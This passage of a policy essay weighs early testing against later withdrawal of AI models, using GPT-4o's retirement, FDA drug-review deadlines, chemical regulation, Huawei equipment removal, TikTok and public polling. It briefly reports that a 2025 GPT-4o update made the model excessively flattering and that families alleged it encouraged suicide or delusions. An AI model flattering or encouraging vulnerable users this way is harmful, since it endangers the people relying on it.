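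Nearly everyone had moved to a newer model by then, and OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time. A phase-out reduces disruption only if people can use the time to prepare. The additional six months probably helped people who used GPT-4o for work, since they could test its successors while keeping the old model. The extra time did less for people attached to its personality, many of whom protested again.

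There were good reasons to retire GPT-4o. An update in April 2025 had made it excessively flattering, and several families had since sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged a relative's suicide or delusions. If those claims are right, the users most upset by the withdrawal may have included some of those most at risk from the model. Losing it might have made some of them safer and put others in danger. OpenAI has not published a comparison of how these users fared before and after the withdrawal.

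### How long a phase-out should last

Advance notice gives users time to prepare for a withdrawal but lets the harm continue for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing a service at once causes 60 units of disruption, that each month of notice halves the disruption, and that the service does a fixed amount of harm every month until it is withdrawn. The table shows the disruption and harm combined.

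| Months of notice | Harm of 2 a month | Harm of 10 a month | Harm of 40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 32 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 19 | 35 | 95 |
| 4 | 11.75 | 43.75 | 163.75 |
| 6 | 12.9 | 60.9 | 240.9 |

If the harm is 2 a month, about four months of notice is best, and if it is 10, two months is best. If it is 40, the government should act at once. Six months of notice, roughly what the Pentagon allowed, is nearly ideal when the harm is 2 but slightly worse than no notice when it is 10.

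A government can often improve on these numbers by reducing the harm during the notice period. It can close the service to new customers, switch off its most dangerous function first, or exempt hospitals for a few months while everyone else moves. It can also reduce disruption by requiring the provider to let users export their records. However, notice doesn't help when the danger grows once people know the deadline. If a government announced that it would withdraw a model in 60 days because it helped attackers, the attackers would use it as much as possible until then.

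### The case for acting late

Supporters of late action can cite Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT. The regulator responded to an actual breach of people's data rather than a predicted one, and within a month it obtained age checks and a new right for users. The best estimates of the block's effect on programmers range from no overall change to a fall of about 6 per cent while it lasted. A licensing system that delayed ChatGPT by a month in every country would have postponed its benefits for far more people, and might still have missed the fault behind the breach.

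Action after wide adoption can also be much less disruptive than a national block. A provider can often repair or roll back a hosted model in days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good, it knew how many people still chose the model. Regulators who wait can get similar usage data and write a rule that covers only the customers, functions or versions that cause the harm. Before release, they would have to guess who will use the model and for what.

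*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* calls the Italian regulator's block a "flawed regulatory endeavour" because officials failed to take account of how generative AI differs from other technologies. That may be fair, but officials who misunderstood the technology would also have written poor rules before release, and they would have been less likely to notice their mistake.

The more serious difficulty is that Italy acted when ChatGPT was four months old and few people needed it. An equally sudden block in 2026 would disrupt companies whose programmers do much of their work through AI agents. The Italian results are therefore better evidence for acting soon after release than for waiting years. The block also came too late to protect the people whose data leaked in March 2023.

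### The harm that a withdrawal prevents

None of these studies measured how much harm the withdrawal prevented. Nobody recorded how many Italian children the age checks kept out, or how much personal information stayed private. VPN use may also have reduced the benefit, because people who reached ChatGPT that way during the block still gave OpenAI their data.

Better records would not entirely solve the problem, because the worst harms are rare. Suppose that a chatbot contributes to one suicide attempt per million users each month, and that a country with five million users blocks it for a month. The block would prevent about five attempts. If the country normally records 1,000 attempts a month, the total varies by about 60 in either direction by chance, so a fall of five would be too small to detect. The chatbot would have to be more than twelve times as dangerous for a one-month block to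 noticeably reduce the total. By contrast, a 6 per cent drop in programmers' output is easy to detect with tens of thousands of programmers.

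## Medicines, chemicals, telecoms equipment and TikTok

Governments have restricted medicines, chemicals and telecoms equipment for much longer than they have restricted AI services, and the United States recently tried to force the sale of TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users. A few practical features of each product affect how much of that experience applies to frontier AI.

| | New versions | Repair of a fault | Remote withdrawal | Agreed test of safety |
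|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Rare | New warning on the label; a changed drug needs new evidence | No | Clinical trials for a named use |
| Industrial chemicals | Almost never | Replacement by another substance | No | Standard toxicity tests, which companies often did not run |
| Telecoms equipment | Hardware lasts for years; software changes often | Software update | No; engineers have to visit each site | None for whether a supplier can be trusted |
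| TikTok | Constant | Change on the company's servers | Yes, within hours | None for covert influence |
| Hosted frontier model | Several a year | Retraining or a new filter | Yes, within hours | None |

### Deadlines for approving medicines

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the agency took too long. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the act, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has to review nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other new drugs, it was 12 months at first and 10 after 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that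 it needed for staff.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 27.8. Clark Nardinelli and other FDA staff disputed the findings the same year.

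In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) used a larger dataset than Carpenter's earlier work, covering the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell steeply after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992. Among 337 drugs from the deadline period, those approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

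An odds ratio can make a difference look larger than it is. If 10 per cent of other drugs get a new boxed warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 means that about 27 per cent of the near-deadline drugs get one, which is 2.7 times the rate.

Carpenter and his colleagues suspect that the FDA rushed the last steps of its reviews. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about hurrying to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. The agency was also less likely to consult its outside advisory committees about drugs with a deadline. But Carpenter and his colleagues did not test whether these shortcuts caused the later safety problems.

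In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that the newer paper left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors in its data. When they corrected the data and added plausible variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. One possible confounder is how difficult a drug is to assess. Reviewers may need all the available time for a drug with worrying trial results, and such a drug may well cause more problems later even if nobody rushed the review. Carpenter and his colleagues matched drugs on several recorded characteristics to reduce this confounding, but they acknowledge that matching cannot rule it out.

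Later studies found similar patterns. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found that drugs approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) looked at informal deadlines. It found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved then have significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. Difficult drugs are less likely to explain this pattern, since there is no obvious reason for them to come up for decision just before a holiday. Rushing therefore probably does some harm, but how much is still uncertain.

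### Safety problems after approval, and the cost of delay

Even a long review misses many safety problems. Downing and his colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, and found at least one for 71 drugs, or 32 per cent. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the FDA nearly always responded by warning doctors and patients while the drug stayed on sale.

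Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis could not show whether regulators were identifying the right number of problems. A high count may reflect poor reviews or good monitoring. The count also depends on which safety actions are included. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 69 per cent of 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, but most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing did not count. Only two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons.

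Slow approval also harms patients who could have benefited from a drug that is still under review. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews that followed a 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. They called that figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the 1992 law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. However, it excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. They also estimated the benefits largely from drug sales and converted them into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer.

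These findings are compatible with Carpenter's, because deadlines can make some decisions worse and still save lives overall. He and his colleagues accept that the net effect may have been positive. But part of the gain probably came from the fees. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, set a time limit for testing AI models but provided no new money.

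### What the drug deadlines imply for a 30-day window

In Carpenter's studies, the risky period is the last two months before a deadline. Every AI review under the 30-day window would fall entirely within that period.

If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market and the agency may lose money, but if AI testers don't finish within 30 days, the developer can go ahead without them. The testers don't issue approvals that they could rush, so the greater danger is that they leave tests unfinished and the developer takes their silence as a sign that the model is safe.

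Short reviews can be adequate. In Downing's data, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had later safety events at less than half the rate of other drugs, probably because many of them were easy to assess. A fixed limit does more damage in difficult cases. Officials could reduce it by listing the tests they did not finish and by asking the developer for more time when they find something they cannot explain. They could also ask for documents and test tools before the 30 days begin, so that they can spend that time on the model itself.

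The FDA has tried something close to a 30-day review. In June 2025, it announced a pilot programme of "national priority vouchers" to cut review times for selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. Companies could submit most of their application before finishing the clinical trial, and the FDA could extend a review if needed. According to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*, the first four approvals came within two months. One was for a combination of cancer drugs that had cut deaths by 54 per cent in a late-stage trial. The FDA also rejected one application.

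Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, doubted that the agency had the staff to work so quickly. Reviewers normally analyse a company's data from scratch. *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*, in The Scientist, quotes him as saying of the agency that it was unclear "what kind of corners it will be cutting". Others complained about how the FDA chose the drugs. The commissioner's office made the decisions using criteria that companies struggled to interpret, and a member of Congress called the programme "shrouded in secrecy". *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reported in November that the agency had awarded no vouchers since the commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May, although the health department said the pilot was continuing.

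It is too early to tell whether these reviews were safe. If the new drugs follow the pattern Downing found, about half of those with a safety problem will have their first recorded event in 2030 or later.

For frontier AI, the comparison with medicines holds best for rare faults, which clinical trials and short model tests both tend to miss. It holds less well for judging results, because a trial tests one drug for one disease and measures benefit and harm in the same patients, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no agreed measure of benefit or harm. Many frontier models are also replaced in much less than 4.2 years, so officials who monitored AI at the pace of drug safety would often be studying a model that few people still used. But a provider can repair a hosted model for every user at once, while a new drug warning works only if doctors notice it and act on it.

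### The chemicals that Congress left in place

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed new chemicals but largely left existing ones alone. A company had to notify the agency at least 90 days before making a new chemical. It did not have to run safety tests first, and if the agency did nothing within the 90 days, the company could begin production.

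About 62,000 substances were already in commerce when the EPA began these reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them. To restrict one, the agency had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the "least burdensome" remedy that would deal with the risk. To order tests, the agency needed evidence that the substance might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and such evidence was difficult to get without tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000. The EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

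Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists heat and causes cancer and lung disease, was one of the five. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing it, in stages. The industry sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The court held that the EPA had not properly considered less burdensome measures, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses, or adequately examined the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos.

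The EPA had estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, but the cost varied widely between products. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost $128 million to $227 million to save three lives, or at least $43 million each. A narrower ban might have had a better chance in court, although the agency would still have had to show that no less burdensome measure would be enough.

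The court left the ban in force for new uses of asbestos and for products that had already disappeared from the market, but companies could keep selling many existing asbestos products.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It must judge whether a chemical is dangerous without considering cost, and may consider cost only when deciding what to do about the danger. It must work through existing chemicals in order of priority, with deadlines. It must reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts, so a company can no longer go ahead merely because the 90 days have passed. In March 2024, more than 32 years after the court ruling, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. It gave some chlorine plants that depend on chrysotile up to 12 years to change their equipment.

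The reform made it harder for an unexamined chemical to reach the market, but it also created a queue. In *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the GAO found that the EPA had typically completed less than a tenth of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days. Like the older rule, the AI framework lets a developer go ahead when the review period ends. If Congress required a decision before release, developers could no longer release a model just because testers had run out of time, but they might face a similar queue unless the testers also got more staff.

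Governments are unlikely to face a backlog of 62,000 frontier models. An exemption for existing hosted models mostly expires by itself, as with the European Union's extension for older models. Open-weight models are more like asbestos, which remains in old buildings long after sales end. But a toxicologist can expose cells or animals to a chemical and expect roughly the same result next year, while an AI model's behaviour can change with the tools and instructions people give it.

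### Huber's case against strict rules for new products alone

The lawyer Peter Huber criticised this pattern in *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983). Regulators usually screen new products and require the company to show that they are safe enough, whereas the government generally has to prove that old products are dangerous. Huber objected that a new product often replaces an older, more dangerous one, so a strict screen can increase the total risk by keeping the old product in use.

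Suppose a widely used medical AI assistant gives a dangerous answer in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and its successor does so in 4. A reviewer who allows no more than 2 would block the successor. If people have 50 million of these conversations a month, each month of delay leads to 3,000 more dangerous answers than the successor would have given, so the strict limit makes patients less safe.

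There are good reasons to treat old and new products differently. A company can usually change a design more cheaply than it can rebuild a factory, and people have already made plans that depend on existing products. A new product also has no record of use, so it may be dangerous in a way that nobody has thought of. And new products do not always replace old ones. If a new pesticide leads farmers to spray more land, it adds to the existing risk.

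American clean-air law grandfathered existing power plants by setting stricter limits for new ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, found that utilities did keep their plants for longer, as Huber's argument implies, but that this had no statistically significant effect on emissions.

His argument applies well to an AI model's mistakes, because a newer model often makes fewer of them. It is less persuasive for misuse. If a new model can break into networks that its predecessor could not, keeping people on the older one prevents some attacks, even if that model has weaker safeguards. A reviewer should therefore compare a new model with what people would use instead. A fixed standard is easier to publish and apply consistently, but it can lead to the result in the medical example.

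### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. American and British officials feared that China's government could use the equipment to spy on phone networks or disrupt them. By the time officials decided to remove the equipment, it was on thousands of masts.

In the United States, mostly small and rural operators had bought the equipment, because it was cheap. In March 2020, Congress passed a law requiring operators that receive certain federal subsidies to remove it, and later that year provided $1.9 billion to reimburse the smaller ones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, approved costs of about $4.98 billion, so it could pay most operators only about 40 cents for each dollar. In May 2024, the FCC's chair told Congress that about 40 per cent of the operators said they could not finish the work without more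 money.

Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, nearly five years after passing the law. Each operator had a year to finish after receiving its first payment, but the FCC granted many of them extensions. In the meantime, operators kept using equipment that Congress considered a threat to national security.

Britain had tried early and continuous testing. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where its own staff examined its products under the supervision of British intelligence. The centre found many flaws, and its oversight board reported in 2018 that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks. The inspectors had difficulty confirming that the source code they read was the code running in the network. British officials attributed the flaws to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state.

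In January 2020, the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the network and limit it to 35 per cent of the rest. Six months later, it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and to remove what they had installed by the end of 2027. The United States had restricted the chips Huawei could buy, and security officials thought they could no longer vouch for products made with unfamiliar substitutes. ZTE was less of a problem in Britain, because officials had advised operators in 2018 not to use its equipment.

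The government estimated that its decisions in 2020 would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years in total. It did not reimburse the operators, which had more time than the American ones and were generally much larger. BT, one of the biggest, moved nearly all its core network traffic off Huawei's equipment but still missed the December 2023 deadline for finishing that work.

The benefit of this spending is hard to judge in either country. Neither has published evidence that Huawei or ZTE used this equipment to attack its networks. Operators could gradually reduce the risk of China disabling the networks in a war, provided peace lasted through the seven-year phase-out. But if spies were already listening, much of the damage would have happened during that period.

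The comparison with AI is closest where the concern is the supplier. A company can change an AI model after an inspection, as Huawei can change its equipment, so a government that tests one version still has to trust the company about the next. The inspections at Banbury also show that inspectors can spend years on a product, find faults, and still be unable to tell ministers whether it is safe to use.

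Engineers had to climb masts to replace Huawei's equipment, whereas a provider can switch off a hosted AI model from its office. But the American shortfall is relevant to models embedded in other systems. If a government ordered hospitals to replace an AI model, the large ones would probably manage, but the small ones might wait years for money and keep using the old model in the meantime. A government that expects to order such a replacement should estimate the cost before it sets the deadline.

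### TikTok

TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, could in theory have given China's government data about American users or changed which videos they saw. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the American business. After January 19, 2025, the law barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok, and American companies from hosting it, unless ByteDance had sold the business. A company that broke this rule could face a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, which for 170 million users could in theory come to $850 billion.

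The TikTok law had unusually clear legal authority for an intervention against a widely used service. Large majorities in both houses of Congress voted for it, and ByteDance had nine months' notice and a hearing in court. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but held that preventing China from collecting so much data about Americans was a sufficient reason for the law. They did not require proof that China had already misused the data.

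TikTok shut down in the United States late on January 18 and came back about 14 hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcing the law. On January 20, he ordered the Justice Department to wait 75 days. Four more orders extended the delay to a year.

The law did not allow this. It let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that ByteDance had binding agreements for a sale and had made significant progress. Trump's first order came a day after the deadline, when there was no such agreement. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February and restored it only after the attorney general assured them by letter that they would not be punished, though a later attorney general might take a different view.

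The sale closed on January 22, 2026, just over a year late. A new American company now runs the service. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15 per cent of the company, and ByteDance holds 19.9 per cent, just under the law's 20 per cent limit. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which retrains it on American users' data. Critics doubted that this arrangement complied with the law, which also forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. If they are right, the law achieved less of its purpose.

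Supporters of late action can point out that the threat of a ban produced a sale without a long shutdown. But if the danger was as urgent as Congress thought, Americans remained exposed to it for a year after the deadline. It would have been difficult for Congress to act before so many people used the app, as supporters of early action might have wanted. TikTok had few American users until ByteDance merged it with another app, Musical.ly, in 2018, and few officials saw a video app for teenagers as a security problem.

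The number of users did not by itself make a ban impossible. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. TikTok had roughly 200 million users there, and it stopped working within days. Many users moved to rival video services, though some performers lost their income. India's government was willing to anger TikTok's users, but in January 2025 neither the outgoing nor the incoming American president was.

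Like TikTok, a hosted AI model is easy to switch off, so a government that orders its withdrawal may find politics a greater obstacle than technology. Developers and their customers might also conclude from the TikTok case that statutory deadlines are negotiable, and see less reason to prepare for the next one.

But a forced sale is less suited to frontier AI. Congress objected to TikTok's owner, and a sale could at least partly remove that objection. If officials think an American company's model is too good at attacking computers, selling it to another American company would not address their concern. A forced sale might make more sense for a Chinese company's hosted assistant, although people could still download the company's open-weight models and run them without the assistant.

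## What surveys show about public acceptance

Large majorities in the United States and Britain support letting the government hold up a new AI model before release, and letting it withdraw one that people already use. Pollsters have asked about these powers separately, and no survey seems to have asked people directly which they would prefer. It is harder to tell how many supporters would still approve if they lost a service themselves, but polls about TikTok and experiments on how people react to losses give some idea.

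### Testing before release

In 2025, Gallup asked American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Among Democrats, 88 per cent chose the rules, as did 79 per cent of both Republicans and independents. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and the United States had few that applied to frontier models.

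Gallup also asked who should test AI systems before release, and 72 per cent of respondents chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent the companies. The figures total more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently pick more than one answer, and those who did not pick the government do not necessarily object to government testing. But the results suggest that many Americans would prefer outside experts to the government officials who do the testing under the 2026 framework.

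The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, comes closest to asking about timing. Respondents chose between a formal government review before wide release and "light-touch oversight", in which the government relies mostly on companies' own tests and steps in mainly after problems occur. They preferred the review by 68 per cent to 20. However, the second option combines late action with self-testing, so some people may have rejected it only because they don't trust companies to test their own systems. The pollsters had also just asked about bioweapons and cyberattacks, and they introduced this question with a comparison to drug approval. In the same poll, 65 per cent wanted review to be compulsory and 22 per cent wanted it voluntary, as it was under the order Trump had signed eight days earlier.

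Support was higher still in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), where 89 per cent wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment. Part of the difference is probably because Verasight let people only support or oppose the idea, while 12 to 18 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents answered "not sure" to its questions about testing and review. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) lists the polling company itself as the sponsor.

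Other sponsored polls had similar results. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, in which 71 per cent of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17 per cent voluntary testing and 12 per cent none. A sponsor can choose the wording and decide which results to publish. Anthropic commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, a sample large enough to leave very little chance error, but as the sponsor the developer could still choose the questions. Open letters are weaker evidence of public opinion than any of these polls. The nearly 150 people who signed the security leaders' letter about Fable 5 chose to do so, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagreed.

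### Power to block or withdraw

Verasight also found that 81 per cent would let the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". Questions about systems already in use are more common in Britain. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 88 per cent of people thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that the fieldwork took place in November 2024 and used a panel based on random sampling, which makes this one of the better surveys on the subject.

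Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports separate British figures of 82 per cent support for mandatory safety testing, 85 per cent for a power to remove harmful tools from public access, and 89 per cent for a power to halt their use if they cause harm. Withdrawal is at least as popular as testing when pollsters describe the product as harmful. But few people would defend a harmful product, and these questions assume that somebody has already settled how dangerous it is, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5.

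The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked the same people about government review of AI before release and once it is in use. It showed them arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had checked. Its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that 79 per cent would require AI programs to pass a government test before use, and 78 per cent would let the government audit programs already in use and make companies fix any problems.

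The near-tie between the proposals is not good evidence that people are indifferent to timing. Nobody had to choose between them, and the late remedy was to repair the program, which takes nothing away from users. The questions in Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) were about programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and banking. Someone denied a loan by such a program may have little reason to miss it if it were withdrawn, unlike someone who writes with ChatGPT every day.

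| Survey | Fieldwork and sample | Proposal | Support | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | July 30–August 7, 2025; 1,202 US adults from opt-in panels | Government test before use | 79% | Republicans 84%, Democrats 81% |
| Program for Public Consultation | Same survey | Audit and repair of programs in use | 78% | Republicans 82%, Democrats 78% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters from web panels | Formal review before release, instead of light-touch oversight | 68% | Republicans 64%, Democrats 76% |
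| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026; 1,690 US adults, recruited partly at random | Independent review before deployment | 89% | Republicans 87%, Democrats 91% |
| Verasight | Same survey | Federal power to block a risky release | 81% | Republicans 80%, Democrats 83% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | November 2024; 3,513 UK residents | Power to stop the use of a seriously harmful product | 88% | Not reported |

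### Opinion during two disputes

Verasight interviewed people during the Fable 5 shutdown and asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, while 56 per cent didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Republicans favoured the government by 38 per cent to 9, and Democrats also trusted it more than the company. On safety disputes in general, 49 per cent of all respondents thought the government should have the final say, and 15 per cent thought the companies should. Verasight did not ask whether the government was right to order the shutdown, and no other pollster seems to have asked either.

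Most of the respondents had nothing to lose from the order. Only 9 per cent of those who had heard of any AI tool had used Claude in the previous month. A poll of the whole population therefore mostly measures the views of people an order does not bind.

Americans were less supportive of government action in an earlier dispute over the military's use of Claude. Morning Consult (2026) polled 1,976 adults on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank. Forty-seven per cent considered penalising Anthropic to be government overreach, while 29 per cent thought it necessary for national security. Thirty-five per cent supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, and 45 per cent opposed it.

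The Pentagon was trying to remove the restrictions a company had placed on its model, so someone who wants strict safety rules could consistently oppose the Pentagon and still want officials to be able to block a dangerous release. It may also be partly true that people like government power in the abstract and dislike it in practice.

### Whether support falls as use grows

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults, conducted between June 16 and July 19, 2026, which asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" was 71 per cent among people who had not used AI in the past month, 70 per cent among light users and 63 per cent among heavy users. Lower support among heavy users would be expected if people who depend on AI object more to regulation,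 but the 8-point gap between heavy users and non-users is within the margin of error for that difference, which is about 9 points. The gap between parties was larger, with 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans answering "too little".

The question also concerns regulation in general, which heavy users might support as long as they kept their assistant. A ban on a popular service is a better test, and the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they would support a government ban on TikTok. Support was 50 per cent in March 2023, 32 per cent in summer 2024 and 34 per cent in early 2025, according to McClain (2025), *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban*. eMarketer's *Support for US TikTok ban wanes* gives 38 per cent for October 2023. *TikTok use grows as ban support falls*, published in March 2026, still gives 34 per cent as the latest result.

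In the 2025 survey of 5,123 adults, 12 per cent of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45 per cent of non-users. Overall support had fallen by 16 points since 2023, to 34 per cent, but growth in TikTok use cannot explain most of that fall. The 2025 figures imply that about a third of adults were users. If the 33-point gap between users and non-users had stayed the same, the share of users would have had to rise by about 48 percentage points to lower overall support by 16 points, which is impossible even if nobody had used TikTok in 2023. Many people must have changed their minds without becoming users, and McClain reports that support fell in both groups.

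There are several other possible reasons for the fall:

- *Publicity.* Pew did the first survey just before and after TikTok's chief executive appeared before Congress on March 23, 2023, as Advocate Channel's *How Americans Feel About a TikTok Ban* notes. Support may have been unusually high that week.
- *Less fear.* The share of adults who saw TikTok as a threat to national security fell from 59 per cent in May 2023 to 49 per cent in early 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 70 to 54 per cent.
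- *Party leaders.* Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, came out against a ban in March 2024. This may have influenced Republicans later, but support had already dropped 12 points by the previous October.

Opposition to a ban rose only from 22 to 32 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and the share of people who were unsure also grew, so not everyone who stopped supporting a ban came to oppose it.

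The reasons people gave are better evidence that reliance matters. Among opponents of a ban, 57 per cent of users said harm to people who earn money through TikTok was a major reason, compared with 31 per cent of non-users. Users were also about twice as likely to mention the information and entertainment it provides. About 75 per cent of each group cited free speech.

TikTok users and non-users also differ in ways unrelated to reliance on the app. For example, distrust of China's government may lead people both to avoid the app and to favour a ban. Support for a ban did not fall after TikTok's brief shutdown in January 2025. A few weeks later, it was 2 percentage points higher than the previous summer, although such a short interruption may not have changed many minds.

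### What experiments on loss and fairness predict

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students and asked the lowest price they would accept for them. Other students, who had no mug, chose between a mug and money at a range of prices. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but the median owner valued the mug at about $7 and the median chooser at about $3. Users might similarly resent losing an AI model more than they would have minded never getting it. Some people who lost GPT-4o without warning in 2025 reacted in ways consistent with loss aversion.

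People's judgements of fairness depend on what they are used to. In a survey published in 1986, respondents considered a car dealer who raised the price of a scarce model by $200. The increase was called unfair by 71 per cent when the dealer had been selling at the list price, but by 42 per cent when the dealer had been giving a $200 discount and stopped. A developer that describes early access as a temporary trial might therefore face less anger if the government later ends it.

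But researchers dispute the size of this effect. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between the prices mug owners asked and buyers offered disappeared when they trained the participants and kept their answers anonymous. AI users can also often switch to another model, which should make losing one less painful.

Research on procedural fairness suggests that officials can reduce resentment by listening to people. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, the experimenter set students a target for a task. Students who could give their opinion before the target was set rated the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, still rated it fairer than did those who could not speak at all. This suggests that a hearing after an emergency withdrawal would help somewhat, though less than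 one beforehand.

The students had little at stake, however. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found in 2019 that people's acceptance of a decision depended more on getting the outcome they wanted than on the procedure. A well-run hearing may therefore do little to help hospital staff accept the loss of their AI model.

None of these experiments concerned AI, and no published survey experiment seems to have varied the timing of an AI restriction. Researchers could describe the same model and danger to everyone, then tell a random half that officials delayed its release for a month and the other half that officials withdrew it for a month after two years of use. They would need roughly 1,600 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in approval. With a larger sample, they could also vary whether officials gave reasons and heard from the developer before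 acting.

In June 2026, Verasight told half its respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had. Republican support was 48 per cent with his name and 59 per cent without it. Approval of an AI restriction might similarly depend on which president ordered it, so researchers would have to keep the politician the same to isolate the effect of timing.

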